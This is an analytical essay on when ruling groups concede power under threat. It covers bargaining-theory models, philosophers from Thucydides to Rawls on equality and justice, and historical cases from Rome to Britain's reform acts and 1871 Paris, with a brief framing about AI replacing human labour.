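# Why ruling groups give up power under threat, and what happens when the two sides are no longer comparable in strength

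## What it takes to force a ruling group to concede

A ruling group, or elite, is the minority that controls a government and can decide whether to share that control. It may be a royal court, a landowning class, a party or a junta. Such groups have sometimes given up some control without first losing a war, for example by letting a parliament vote on the budget or by extending the franchise (the right to vote) to more people. Some explanations are based on rulers coming to believe that sharing was right, and others on pressure from people outside the group, who could harm it if it refused, so that it gave up some control to keep the rest.

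The pressure explanation holds only if the people outside the ruling group are strong enough, compared with that group, for their anger to matter. It is not obvious how close the two sides have to be to capability parity, which means rough equality in what each can do to the other. The answer matters more if AI systems come to do the work and the soldiering that rulers now need people for.

Outsiders have leverage over a ruling group if they can credibly threaten to overthrow it by force or mass revolt, or to hurt it by withholding work, taxes, military service or obedience. A general strike that brings down a government combines the two threats, but they depend on different things, and a population can lose one and keep the other.

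### Money is one thing, a share in decisions another

A concession is anything a ruling group gives up under pressure, whether a transfer of money and services or a share in decisions. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023), a review of research on dictatorships, separates the two by how much the ruler would lose by taking the concession back. It counts a deal as power sharing only if the deal divides the spoils and also shifts enough power to the other side to make reneging harmful to the ruler. A deal that only divides the spoils is a "pure spoils transfer". The review's example is Saudi Arabia and its oil-rich neighbours, where citizens get lucrative public jobs and in return stay out of political organisation. The jobs may be worth a great deal, but they don't give citizens the power to stop the ruler from taking them away.

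Meng and colleagues count the post of defence minister as shared power, rather than just a well-paid job, because a minister with direct access to the senior officers can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to take the post back. A seat in a legislature may or may not count as shared power, depending on how easily the ruler can close the legislature.

Formal power, which economists call de jure power, is what law and institutions assign, such as the vote. Actual power, or de facto power, is what a group can force through by its own strength, whatever the law says. Argentina shows how much the two can differ. *Democratization as a cost-saving device* (Angeles, 2008) describes how a 1912 law gave every male citizen over eighteen a secret and compulsory vote. The opposition Radical party won the presidency in 1916 and dominated elections until a military coup in 1930. The new rulers left the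 law in place, and turnout in 1937 was higher than in 1916, 1922 or 1928, but fraud and bans kept the Radicals out of the presidency. Angeles still reads the story hopefully, because the Radicals remained the country's largest political movement and he thinks the shift of strength away from the elite was permanent.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) make the general argument in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* that a change in formal power gives people a reason to invest in actual power, and that this investment can partly or fully offset the change. This can produce what they call a captured democracy, which survives as a democracy but chooses economic institutions that favour the elite. The vote is therefore valuable to newly enfranchised people only as long as something besides the law backs it.

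### Pricing the threat to overthrow

The standard way to value a threat of force comes from the study of wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have divided. Suppose two sides are splitting $100, and either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all of it. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of 100, minus 20), so neither should accept less than $30. Every split from 31–69 to 69–31 is better than war for both sides, and Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range.

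A ruling group and its challengers could be in the same position. The ruling group holds a prize worth 100, and the challengers have none of it. The challengers would win a revolt with probability p, and they would lose 10 by fighting, whatever the outcome. A revolt would bring them 100p minus 10 on average, which is the least they will accept in return for not revolting.

| Chance of winning (p) | Least they accept if revolt costs 10 | Least they accept if revolt costs 30 |
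|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A threat is credible if its maker would gain by carrying it out after the other side refused the demand. If revolting costs the challengers 10 and their chance of winning, p, is 0.1, they gain nothing by revolting. At any lower p they lose, so a ruler who can work this out will ignore them. Concessions shrink as the challengers become weaker relative to the ruler, and stop at a threshold. In this example the threshold is far below equal strength, and challengers with a one-in-five chance of winning can still extract 10.

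How much of this survives a change in the assumptions?

Because the ruler makes the offer here, it keeps the gains from avoiding a fight. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows why: a side that offers its opponent exactly what fighting would bring keeps everything that fighting would have destroyed. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 and each would lose 10 in a revolt. At even odds, the ruler concedes 40 and keeps 60, whereas fighting would leave it with 40. If the challengers could make the final offer, they would get the 60 instead. In both cases, the threshold for forcing a concession is p = 0.1, because challengers with a lower chance of winning would be worse off revolting.

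The threshold depends on whether failed rebels lose anything beyond the prize. In Powell's model, fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, so the least a side will accept is p(1 − d) of it, where p is its chance of winning. With d at 0.2, that is 40% of the prize at even odds and 8% at p = 0.1. It stays above zero as long as the side has any chance of winning, so there is no threshold. This is because the model's losers lose only the prize they failed to win. Failed rebels tend to lose more than that, so a fixed cost seems the better assumption for revolts. But the threshold comes from that assumption, and it would be wrong to treat it as a law.

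Concessions also depend on how much harm the rebels would suffer by revolting, which the last column of the table raises to 30. A ruling group can shrink its concessions by reducing the rebels' chances of winning or by making revolt more harmful to them, and the second method works even against an equally strong opponent. If the harm is 50, rebels with an even chance of winning can extract nothing. Equal fighting strength is therefore not enough to force a concession, and the earlier cases showed that it is not strictly necessary either.

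Whether challengers have a credible threat also depends on what they already receive. In Powell's terms, a party is dissatisfied only when it expects more from fighting than from the status quo. Challengers who already receive 30 of the 100 have a credible threat only if p is above 0.4. Angeles adds the cost of making the threat. The poor have to organise marches, enforce strikes and block roads, and they earn no wages while they do it. If that costs them 5, they gain nothing by making a threat at p = 0.15, which brings in only 5.

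Both sides also have to know p. If each of Fearon's parties is certain of winning, each holds out for $80 of the $100, and no split satisfies both. Talking may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength and the other knows it. In Fearon's example, the war between Russia and Japan in 1904, the Russians badly underrated the Japanese forces. Japan could not correct them by announcing its strength, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. A government that has never faced a serious rising may be in the Russians' position. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a single war is close to explaining why a tossed coin landed on heads. If that carries over to revolts, the table indicates what rulers should concede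 on average but is a poor guide to what any one of them did.

The last assumption in these calculations, that the challengers act as a single person, is the least realistic. They are thousands or millions of people, each of whom would rather let others take the risk. Because of this collective action problem, p can be close to zero even for a population that would win easily if everyone rose up.

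### Pricing the threat to withhold

Workers can also force concessions without a battle, by refusing to work. Suppose a group of workers produces 60 for the ruler. The ruler would pay them up to 60 to keep working, but would do better without them if they demanded more. That makes 60 a ceiling on their pay, whereas the revolt arithmetic gave a floor. How far below the ceiling their pay falls depends on which side can hold out longer. If the workers have a week's savings and the ruler has a year's grain, their threat to stop working is not very credible.

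Now a machine appears that does the same work for 15. The most the ruling group would pay falls by three quarters, to 15, because at 16 it would buy the machine. The workers are as skilled and productive as before, but their replacement cost has fallen. Replacement cost is what the ruling group would have to spend to get the same work or service from someone or something else, and it sets the most the group would pay. Cheaper foreign labour or hired soldiers would have had the same effect.

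The machine does not change p, the workers' chance of winning a revolt, at least so long as it only does their old job. Conversely, a people with no hope of winning a fight may still produce the 60 that the ruler lives on. Being able to win battles is different from being hard to replace, so a ruling group can be far superior in force and still be quite dependent on the people it rules.

That dependence can produce limits on a ruler's power as well as wages. Meng and colleagues describe a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which a ruler survives only if agents do burdensome work for the regime, such as defending it against invaders. Once they have done it, the ruler gains by refusing to pay them. The agents expect this, so they do not fight, and the ruler falls. The ruler can prevent this by letting the agents meet in a court or a parliament, where they learn of any cheating. A ruler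 who cheats one of them then faces opposition from all of them, so the promise of payment becomes believable and the agents do their work. In this model the ruler accepts a constraint because it needs the agents, and the constraint makes it safer. A ruler who could replace the agents would probably have much less use for the parliament.

### Why a deal can fail when both sides want it

The calculations so far explain how much a ruler should transfer, but not why a ruler would share power. A ruler facing p = 0.5 should hand over 40 and keep every cabinet seat. But challengers have reason to refuse that offer when they expect to be weaker later.

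A commitment problem arises when someone cannot make a promise believable because they will later be free to break it. Fearon argues that states face this problem because no authority stands above them to enforce a deal. Meng and colleagues quote the political scientist Milan Svolik making the same point about dictatorships, where no independent body can hold the main players to their agreements. Fearon's example is preventive war. A declining state knows that its rival will grow stronger and then demand more, and the rival cannot bind itself to hold back. The declining state may then attack at once to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even though both sides agree about their relative strength and neither has any secrets.

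The earlier example, extended over ten years, shows how this works inside a country. The prize is now 100 a year, or 1,000 in all, and each side loses 100 once if there is a revolt. This year the challengers are organised and p is 0.5, so revolting now is worth 400 to them. Both sides would do better if the ruler gave the challengers 45 a year, because the challengers would get 450 and the ruler 550, while a revolt would leave each with 400. But if the movement will have dispersed by next year and p will have dropped to 0.1, the challengers can't count on that deal. With 900 still to come, they would then gain 90 from a revolt and lose 100, so the ruler could stop sharing without provoking one. The most the ruler can credibly offer is all of this year's 100, which is less than 400, so the challengers revolt. If p fell only to 0.45, the threat of revolt next year would still be worth 305 to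 them. Together with this year's 100, that makes 405, slightly more than they would get by fighting now.

Powell turns this into a general condition. Let M₁ be what the ruler could secure by fighting, M₂ what the challengers could, B the value of everything there is to divide, and δ the weight that both put on the next period compared with this one. Peace breaks down when

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

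The left side is the shift in strength, and the right side is what the parties save by not fighting. In the ten-year example (with no discounting, so δ is 1), the ruler could secure 400 this year and 710 next year. That shift of 310 exceeds the saving of 200, and no promise can cover the gap. Large, rapid shifts in strength wreck deals, but slow ones may not.

Powell finds that the same condition applies when the concession itself shifts the balance of power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass and then has to bargain without it. Fearon had shown that although each such concession invites the next demand, the weaker side can keep yielding without a fight if each step changes the odds of winning only slightly. A sudden, large change in the odds can make war certain. In Powell's version, where fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, the change has to reach about d/(1 − d) to do so,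 or 0.25 when d is 0.2. A ruling group deciding whether to give up command of the army faces a problem similar to that of the state with the mountain pass, but one adding a few thousand voters to the rolls probably does not.

Economists' leading model of franchise extension starts with challengers who are strong today and expect to be weak tomorrow. They can ask for a share in power, most obviously the vote, that will keep benefiting them after their strength has gone. Angeles offers a reason for wanting the vote that does not depend on fading strength. Even if a frightened elite set exactly the taxes that the poor would vote for, the poor would have to mount a fresh threat every year to keep them, and voting is easier.

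A ruler who grants a vote is also promising to honor it. Where institutions are weak, rulers cannot credibly hand power to them, a problem Meng and colleagues call a catch-22. After Sudan's regime change in 2019, the army promised elections within 39 months, but as of 2022 it was still in charge. Where the law cannot restrain a ruler, challengers need force of their own to defend what they have won, and they can use the same force to seize the rest. Meng and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a calculating ruler to share power. The challengers must be able to punish a refusal, by revolt or by leaving, they must be willing to seize no more once they have their share, and the ruler must find the loss of income and control bearable.

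### How much parity?

Jack Paine, who co-wrote that review, finds in his work on dictators that a ruler has an incentive to share power only with challengers of middling strength. If the challengers are weak or very strong, the ruler's survival is assured without sharing. Even when the challengers are of middling strength, the ruler may refuse because of the income it would lose, and bring on a conflict it could have avoided. The ten-year example helps explain why a ruler need not share power with very strong challengers. If p stayed at 0.5, the challengers could collect their money every year just by threatening the ruler, who would never need to give them a vote to keep the peace.

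A group can win concessions without being as strong as the ruling group, and more strength does not always bring it more power. Lasting strength can bring steady transfers, while strength that is about to fade can bring the right to vote or a war. A group that is hard to replace may win concessions even if it has no prospect of winning a fight. The arithmetic shows that there can be a minimum strength needed to force a concession, and that this minimum depends on costs, expectations and who else could do the work. We cannot tell from the arithmetic where the minimum lay for any actual ruling group, or whether a ruling group that had pulled far enough ahead would still have any reason to share power.

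## Rough equality as a condition of agreement, from Thucydides to Rawls

In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers against Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. Before attacking, the generals sent envoys to talk the island's leaders into surrendering. The historian Thucydides's account of the talks, known as the Melian dialogue, contains the best-known statement of the idea that only parties of similar strength get fair terms. The envoys refuse to discuss whether Athens has a right to its empire. They tell the Melians that practical people know "the standard of justice depends on the equality of power to compel", and that otherwise the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it.

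The Athenian envoys mean military equality, which Melos lacks. They still offer to let the Melians keep their land if they become tribute-paying allies. Athens would gain by not destroying them, so the Melians have something to bargain with even though they have almost no chance of winning.

Since the envoys won't hear arguments about justice, the Melians appeal to Athenian self-interest. Any state may one day lose a war, they argue, and will then want the victors to listen to appeals to fairness. Athens would need this more than most, because so many people would want revenge on it. The envoys answer that they fear their own subjects more than they fear Sparta, and that those subjects would take a neutral Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness. The Athenians are therefore responding to a threat of overthrow themselves, but it comes from their subjects rather than from the Melians.

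The Melians refused, counting on Spartan help that did not come. After a siege the Athenians killed the grown men and sold the women and children as slaves. Thucydides was in exile at the time and probably didn't hear the talks, so the dialogue is better evidence of how an informed Athenian thought about power than of what anyone said.

The envoys' remark can be read as a prediction that the strong will concede nothing to the weak, or as a moral claim that the strong owe them nothing. The envoys seem to mean mostly the prediction, because they set justice aside and never claim to be in the right. Later writers often shift from one reading to the other without saying so.

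### Hobbes and the power to kill

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagines people living without a government. He admits that some are stronger or cleverer than others, but thinks the differences too small to matter. In his view, people are equal because they are all vulnerable. Even "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger.

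This equality leads first to war. People of equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, so two who want the same thing become enemies, and each has reason to strike first. The danger then gives everyone a reason to make peace on equal terms, with each person giving up as much freedom to act against others as he wants them to give up against him.

Hobbes thinks that believing they are equal may be enough for people to secure equal terms. In *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan*, he attacks Aristotle's view that nature makes some people fit to command and others to serve. He adds that even if Aristotle were right, people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so their equality "must be admitted". This fits the bargaining arithmetic, in which a side's demands depend on what it expects from a fight. But relying on this belief is risky, because a side can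 overrate its chances, as the Melians did.

Hobbes also considers what would happen without equality. In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he writes that "any man of power irresistible" would have had no reason to seek other people's consent and could have ruled them as he saw fit. He holds that such power would have given the man the right to rule as well as the ability. Hobbes is explaining God's right to rule, and does not think any human being has such power.

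Hobbes is an awkward precedent for a theory of shared power. He describes private people, equal to one another and without a government, who agree to set up a sovereign strong enough to keep them all in awe. Their equality makes the agreement possible, but the agreement creates a ruler far stronger than any of them. They keep a right to resist anyone who comes to kill them, but using it against a ruler with an army would require them to join together, which runs into the collective action problem.

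### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume requires much less equality. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that people have rules of justice, chiefly about property, because the rules are useful, and that the rules don't apply where they are useless. People who had everything in abundance would never have invented property, and the survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will save them.

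He then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment", however badly we provoked them. We would be bound by humanity to treat them gently, but not restrained by justice, and they could own nothing that we wanted. Our dealings with them would not count as society, which in Hume's view "supposes a degree of equality". Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that this limit on inequality was new. In his earlier *Treatise*, Hume had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as the conditions of justice.

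The degree of equality Hume requires falls far short of parity. The creatures he places outside society can't resist at all, so on a strict reading, anyone who can hurt a stronger neighbour even slightly is still inside it. Similarly, challengers in the revolt calculation could win concessions with far less than an even chance of success.

In a less famous passage two paragraphs later, Hume writes that if each person could satisfy all his own wants and had no dealings with anyone else, he would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. But people do need one another, and the rules of justice spread from the family to groups of families, and then to separate societies that trade "for mutual convenience and advantage". A group might therefore fall outside justice, as Hume understands it, either because it can do no harm or because nobody needs it. The first corresponds to losing the threat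 to overthrow, and the second to losing the threat to withhold.

Hume thinks animals fit his claim, but his example of the Europeans in America does not fit it very well. He writes that their great superiority over the Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" toward them as toward animals, and made the Europeans throw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The word "imagine" suggests that the Europeans were wrong about how powerless the Indians were. The Europeans also abandoned the humanity that was supposed to protect the powerless when justice did not apply.

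Hume's other example is women. In many nations, he writes, men have reduced women to something like slavery and deny them all property, and men united have enough bodily force to maintain this. Yet women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" by their charm and address, and thereby share "in all the rights and privileges of society". Hume greatly overstates women's gains. For more than a century after he wrote, English common law gave a husband his wife's earnings and movable goods. But he describes a way to gain rights without equal force. Men's superiority depended on their standing together, and women could win them over one at a time. If that is possible, we cannot always work out who has to concede by comparing the two sides' total strength.

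### From Hume's conditions to a contract

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls adopted Hume's conditions and called them the circumstances of justice, "the normal conditions under which human cooperation is both possible and necessary". Under these conditions, many people share a territory with enough resources to make cooperation worthwhile but not enough to satisfy everyone. They have roughly similar physical and mental powers, and all are vulnerable to attack. Nussbaum (2005) explains that the similarity matters to Rawls because it means no one can dominate the others, and that he treats it as his version of the state of nature.

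But Rawls asks what principles people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, where they can't bargain with whatever strength they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the veil deprives them of all knowledge of their personal characteristics and social circumstances. A strong man can't hold out for better terms if he doesn't know that he is strong. Rough equality of power is one of the background conditions that make rules of justice necessary, but it is the veil that puts the parties on an equal footing when they choose those rules.

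Rawls is gentler than Hobbes towards those whom justice doesn't cover. In a passage quoted in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of Brian Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989), Rawls writes that we don't seem to owe "strict justice" to creatures without the capacity for a sense of justice. He adds that cruelty to animals is wrong and that we have duties of compassion and humanity towards them. The test he applies to animals is their moral capacity rather than their strength.

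In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier returns to bargainers who know what they have. He argues that moral rules are the limits self-interested people would accept because everyone gains by cooperating within them. The parties need not be equally strong, but each must be able to offer enough that the others gain by cooperating with them.

Gauthier also tries to keep threats out of the bargain, and he explains why with a story in which masters offer to stop using force if their slaves will go on serving them. This would spare both sides the burdens of coercion, but once the force has gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving on those terms. Gauthier concludes that a stable agreement has to start from a position in which nobody has gained by making someone else worse off. He accepts that where people are very unequal, the stronger may gain most by coercion, and that his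 theory gives them no reason to stop. He also accepts that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of mutual benefit.

### Whether the strong will concede, and whether they should

Barry accepts Hume's theory as a prediction but not as a moral claim. He writes that it has "impressive explanatory power" as an account of when moral constraints will work. It explains why victors killed and enslaved the people they defeated, why European settlers nearly exterminated the native peoples of North America and Australia, and why humans treat other animals as they do. But Barry denies that it establishes what anyone owes others, since a bargain may suit both parties and still fail an impartial examination. He argues that once we admit that bears suffer from bear-baiting, we have a basis for condemning it, whether or not the bears could retaliate.

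Martha Nussbaum objects that a contract among rough equals for mutual advantage has no proper place for people with severe mental disabilities, her main case. She makes the objection in *Beyond the Social Contract* (2003), lectures that she developed into *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). If we include them fully, it can't be because we expect to profit. She bases their claim to support on "the dignity of our human need itself". The same objection applies between countries. Average income in the richest country was about 3 times that in the poorest in 1820 and 72 times in 1992, according to United Nations figures that Nussbaum quotes. If people owed justice only to their rough equals, this growing gap would have weakened the claims of the poorest countries, which is hard to believe.

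Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, points out that Gauthier's agreement is purely hypothetical, so a small child's inability to consent does not by itself put the child outside morality. This helps contract theorists account for people who cannot make agreements, but not for people with nothing to offer, because self-interested bargainers who knew their own strength would have no reason to include them in a hypothetical agreement either.

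Rawls's veil allows a better reply. Anyone behind it might turn out to be powerless, so everyone has a reason to choose rules that protect the powerless. Rough equality is then the usual setting in which people need rules, but a person doesn't have to be strong to have a claim under them. This works well for ordinary adults who have lost their leverage, for instance because their ruler has bought better weapons. It works less well for the people Nussbaum has in mind because, as Loewe objects in *Beyond contractarian limits of justice*, Rawls's parties still assume they will have a minimum of mental and physical capacities in real life. Barry thinks the veil could in principle cover every creature that can suffer, but he doubts that it helps much to ask what one would choose as a cat or a flea.

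Gauthier can explain why it is in a strong person's interest to keep the rules, but only when the other side has something to offer. Rawls can explain what the strong owe even to people with no leverage, but actual rulers are not behind a veil of ignorance. They know how strong they are, and a ruler who doesn't care about fairness has no reason to act as if he didn't know his own strength.

The prediction can therefore be right even if the moral claim is wrong. A calculating ruler will offer nothing to challengers who are too weak to gain from a revolt. It follows that the ruler owes them nothing only if nobody owes anything they would not gain by giving. That principle would mean that a thief who was sure of getting away owed nothing to his victim, which very few people believe. The massacre at Melos was wrong even if the Athenians were right about how strong states behave.

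Nussbaum's evidence casts some doubt on the prediction itself. In 1892 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the Cambridge public schools to exclude a boy because of a mental disability. In 1972 a federal court ruled that the schools of Washington, D.C., had to educate such children even when money was short, and in 1975 Congress extended the duty to the whole country. Nussbaum takes the growing inclusion of disabled people as evidence that people do pursue justice for its own sake. The children could not have revolted and had no labour to withhold. But they had advocates who could go to court for them, and presumably parents who could vote, so they weren't as powerless as Hume's imaginary creatures. The native peoples in Barry's examples had few such allies among the settlers.

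## Concessions made under pressure, from Rome to 1919

According to Roman tradition, the patricians, the families who held the city's chief offices, first had to share power in 494 BC, when their army walked away. Most of the soldiers were plebeians, the citizens outside those families, and many were in debt to creditors who treated them badly.

Livy writes in *Ab urbe condita*, his history of Rome, that the senate refused debt relief to soldiers who had just come home victorious. Fearing conspiracies if the soldiers disbanded, the senate ordered them out again on the pretext of a new war and held them to the oath they had sworn to the consuls, the two heads of government. The soldiers first thought of killing the consuls to escape the oath, but instead marched to the Sacred Mount, a hill three miles away, where they fortified a camp and waited quietly. People in the city panicked because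 nobody knew what would happen if a foreign enemy attacked while the soldiers were away, and the senate sent an envoy to make peace.

The plebeians won their own officials, the tribunes, who could protect them against the consuls and whom nobody could lawfully harm. No patrician could hold the office. Livy lists no terms about debt, but in the other full account, by the Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus, the senate's envoys also promise debt relief. The patricians kept control of the consulship and the priesthoods. The office of tribune lasted as long as the Republic. In 287 BC, after another withdrawal, the plebeians' assembly gained the power to pass laws binding on all Romans.

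Historians often describe the plebeians' withdrawal from Rome as a military strike, which would make it a threat to withhold service. Bradley (2017), in *Mobility and Secession in the Early Roman Republic*, thinks they were threatening to leave for good. People moved easily between the towns of central Italy, and he calls the secession a "paused migration" that could have ended in a new settlement, perhaps on enemy land. Plutarch has the plebeians say that they could find air, water and a grave anywhere in Italy, and that Rome gave them nothing more except the chance to die fighting for the rich.

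How much of this happened is uncertain. Macksoud, a classicist at Stanford, points out that both full accounts come from Rome under Augustus, more than 450 years after the event. Bradley reports that most historians accept the secession of 287 BC, but that their views of the earlier ones range from complete scepticism to cautious acceptance. Some suspect that Roman writers modelled the early secessions on the last one. Koptev argues in *The Making of Plebeian Secessions in Roman Historiography* (2018) that these writers used evidence of archaic customs to support their story of a struggle between the orders. Bradley accepts the secession of 494 BC, though not all its details, partly because it is so unlike the violent civil conflicts in Greek histories.

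Macksoud also finds that Dionysius tells the story as a bargaining problem, with speeches about difficulties such as free riding, to fit Greek ways of writing history. If the story fits modern bargaining theory well, that may be partly because of how Dionysius told it. The tribunes certainly existed, but we know much less about how the plebeians got them.

### Britain, 1830–1832

Britain's reforms left far better records. In the autumn of 1830, farm labourers across southern England smashed threshing machines and burned hayricks in the Swing riots, named after the fictitious "Captain Swing" whose signature appeared on threatening letters. The labourers wanted work and higher wages rather than votes.

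On 22 November Earl Grey, who had become prime minister hours earlier, told the House of Lords that he would relieve distress but suppress "outrages" with "severity and vigour", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The courts later hanged 19 rioters and sent nearly 500 to Australia. Grey also promised to reform Parliament, but rejected universal suffrage. "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution," he said, and he wanted to reform "to preserve, and not to overthrow".

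In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson quote this speech as evidence that fear drove reform, though they date it to 1831. It is good evidence, but Grey was speaking to peers who disliked reform and needed a reason to accept it. He had also favoured reform since the 1790s, so the riots can't have given him the idea. They may have helped him win votes for it. Economists have since tried to test this by comparing places near the riots with places further away.

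The Lords rejected Grey's reform bill in October 1831. Rioters then burned much of central Bristol over three days, and perhaps 250 people were killed or wounded. When the Lords blocked the next bill in May 1832, Grey resigned and the king asked the Duke of Wellington, who opposed reform, to form a government. Reformers threatened to stop paying taxes and urged people to withdraw their gold from the Bank of England, so the government faced a threat to withhold money as well as a possible uprising.

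The government still had an army. UK Parliament's *Reform and the Birmingham connection* notes that a cavalry regiment, the Scots Greys, garrisoned Birmingham, where the banker Thomas Attwood had organised the best-known reform association. But one trooper, Alexander Somerville, later wrote that he and others had let it be known they would not attack peaceful reformers.

Wellington could not form a government, so Grey returned to office. King William IV reluctantly agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the bill's opponents in the Lords. The opponents abstained to prevent this, and the bill became law on 7 June. In a speech reprinted by The Peel Web, a history site, Grey defended the plan as a way to prevent a permanent collision between the two Houses. The final pressure on the Lords therefore came from inside the ruling group, although the king would probably not have agreed to the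 plan without public unrest.

About 813,000 people could vote after the 1832 Reform Act, out of a population of roughly 24 million. Salmon (2025), in *The 1832 Reform Act*, puts the increase at around 314,000, which took the electorate from 11 to 18 per cent of adult men. The Open University's *Parliamentary reform* gives a rise from 366,000 to 650,000, but only for England and Wales.

Some people lost the vote. New rules cut the electorate of Maldon, in Essex, from over 3,000 to 716, and Salmon estimates that across the boroughs at least one existing voter lost the vote for every three people who gained it. Landowners did well because English counties gained 62 MPs, for a total of 144. This was almost as many as the 63 seats that went to the growing industrial towns. Voting was still public, and tenant farmers mostly voted the same way as their landlords.

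Grey's Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, who could have supplied a revolt with money and leaders, and Parliament never took it back. The labourers who had burned hayricks in 1830 did not get the vote.

### London and Copenhagen, 1848

Many working people felt cheated by the 1832 Act, and this helped create Chartism, a mass movement for votes for all men, a secret ballot and four other reforms of Parliament. After a revolution in Paris overthrew the French king in February 1848, the Chartists called a meeting for 10 April on Kennington Common, south of the Thames. They planned to march from there to Parliament with a petition that they said had more than five million signatures.

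The government put Wellington in charge of defending London. He kept several thousand troops out of sight, and the authorities swore in around 85,000 special constables, many of them middle-class men of the kind who had gained the vote in 1832. The police told the Chartist leader, Feargus O'Connor, that the march could not cross the bridges, and he sent the crowd home. The petition went to Parliament by cab, and clerks there counted fewer than two million signatures.

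Parliament initially conceded none of the Chartists' six demands. During the 1850s Lord John Russell proposed several times to give better-off workers the vote, as a precaution against a revival of radicalism. The historian Stephen Lee, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, writes that the Commons was largely hostile because "it saw no need for it". Parliament eventually enacted five of the six demands, but did not give all men the vote until 1918.

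Denmark's king gave way without a fight that spring. Frederick VII inherited almost absolute power in January 1848 and announced within days, before the revolution in Paris, that he would grant a constitution. On 21 March a crowd of perhaps 15,000 walked to his palace in Copenhagen to demand new ministers and a free constitution. Their address made a polite threat, asking him not to drive the nation to help itself in desperation. The king replied that he had already dismissed his ministers.

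In *Democracy by mistake*, a study of how democracies began, Treisman (2020) counts Frederick among the few rulers who consciously chose reform. The order of events supports this view, at least for the promise of a constitution. The crowd probably affected how much the king conceded and how fast. Frederick also faced the threat of rebellion among his German-speaking subjects in Schleswig and Holstein, which gave him reason to want the Danes on his side.

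The constitution of 1849 gave the vote to most men over thirty who had their own household, but excluded servants and men on poor relief. The king still chose the ministers. Most of the new voters kept their vote after a revision in 1866, but it counted for less because large landowners and taxpayers gained a privileged position in the upper house. The king did not accept a government that rested on a majority in the lower house until 1901.

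### Britain, 1866–1867

British politicians took up reform again in the 1860s. Between 1859 and 1865 the Liberal prime minister, Lord Palmerston, and the Conservative leader, Lord Derby, had worked together to keep franchise reform off Parliament's agenda. Palmerston died in 1865, and a sharp economic downturn followed. In 1866 Russell, now prime minister, proposed extending the vote modestly. Conservatives led in the Commons by Benjamin Disraeli joined right-wing Liberals to defeat the proposal, and Russell's government fell.

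In July the new Conservative government, under Derby, closed Hyde Park to a meeting of the Reform League, which campaigned for votes for all men. Crowds pulled down the railings and fought the police on and off for several days. The League called another meeting there in May 1867. The government banned it and assembled police and troops, but then let the meeting go ahead. It had enough force to clear the park but did not want to face the political consequences of using it.

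Disraeli had only 290 seats against 360. He first proposed a smaller extension of the vote than the Liberals had, could not get a majority for it, and switched to a bill more radical than theirs. The Act raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and according to Acemoglu and Robinson, workers now outnumbered other voters in every urban constituency. Women and most farm labourers still had no vote, and employers and landlords could see how people voted until the secret ballot began in 1872. The reform lasted, and another in 1884 doubled the electorate.

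Historians disagree about why a Conservative government passed the Reform Act of 1867. Trevelyan and Harrison stress the threat of violence, and Searle writes that agitation in the country "clearly did much" to persuade Derby's ministers to pass a bill quickly, whatever its terms. Gertrude Himmelfarb stresses party advantage, as politicians expected the new voters to be grateful to them. Maurice Cowling argues that Conservative MPs followed Disraeli because, if his bill failed, the Liberals might pass a reform designed to suit themselves.

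Acemoglu and Robinson side with the historians who stress fear. They point out that the Conservatives lost the election of 1868, though they admit this does not prove what Disraeli had expected. A better argument is that the Act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs, where his party was weak, and by only 45 per cent in the counties, where it was strong. A party looking for votes would not have chosen that. But Disraeli also limited the transfer of seats from the counties to the boroughs, which protected his party where it mattered most. Fear of unrest could explain why there had to be a bill, and party rivalry could explain much of what was in it.

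The politicians' own words support more than one reading. Derby called the bill "a leap in the dark", which suggests he wasn't sure the new voters would support his party. Lord Elcho, one of the rebel Liberals, feared that democracy would let the poor tax the rich. Viscount Cranborne, a leading Conservative opponent of reform, called the struggle "a battle not of parties, but of classes".

### Paris, 1871

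French workers won the vote in 1848, when they brought down the monarchy and pushed reluctant Republican leaders into giving it to all men. Before that, less than one per cent of the population could vote. In June 1848 the army crushed a workers' rising in Paris, and in 1850 the assembly took the vote away from 2.8 million men. Louis-Napoleon restored it when he seized power in 1851, but he managed elections so closely that the vote was little danger to him.

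Napoleon III's regime collapsed in 1870 when Prussia defeated France. Paris still had its National Guard, a citizen militia with rifles and cannon. In March 1871 the new government, under Adolphe Thiers, sent soldiers to take the cannon, but many refused to fire on the crowd. Thiers withdrew to Versailles, and Parisians elected a council, the Commune, which demanded self-government for the city.

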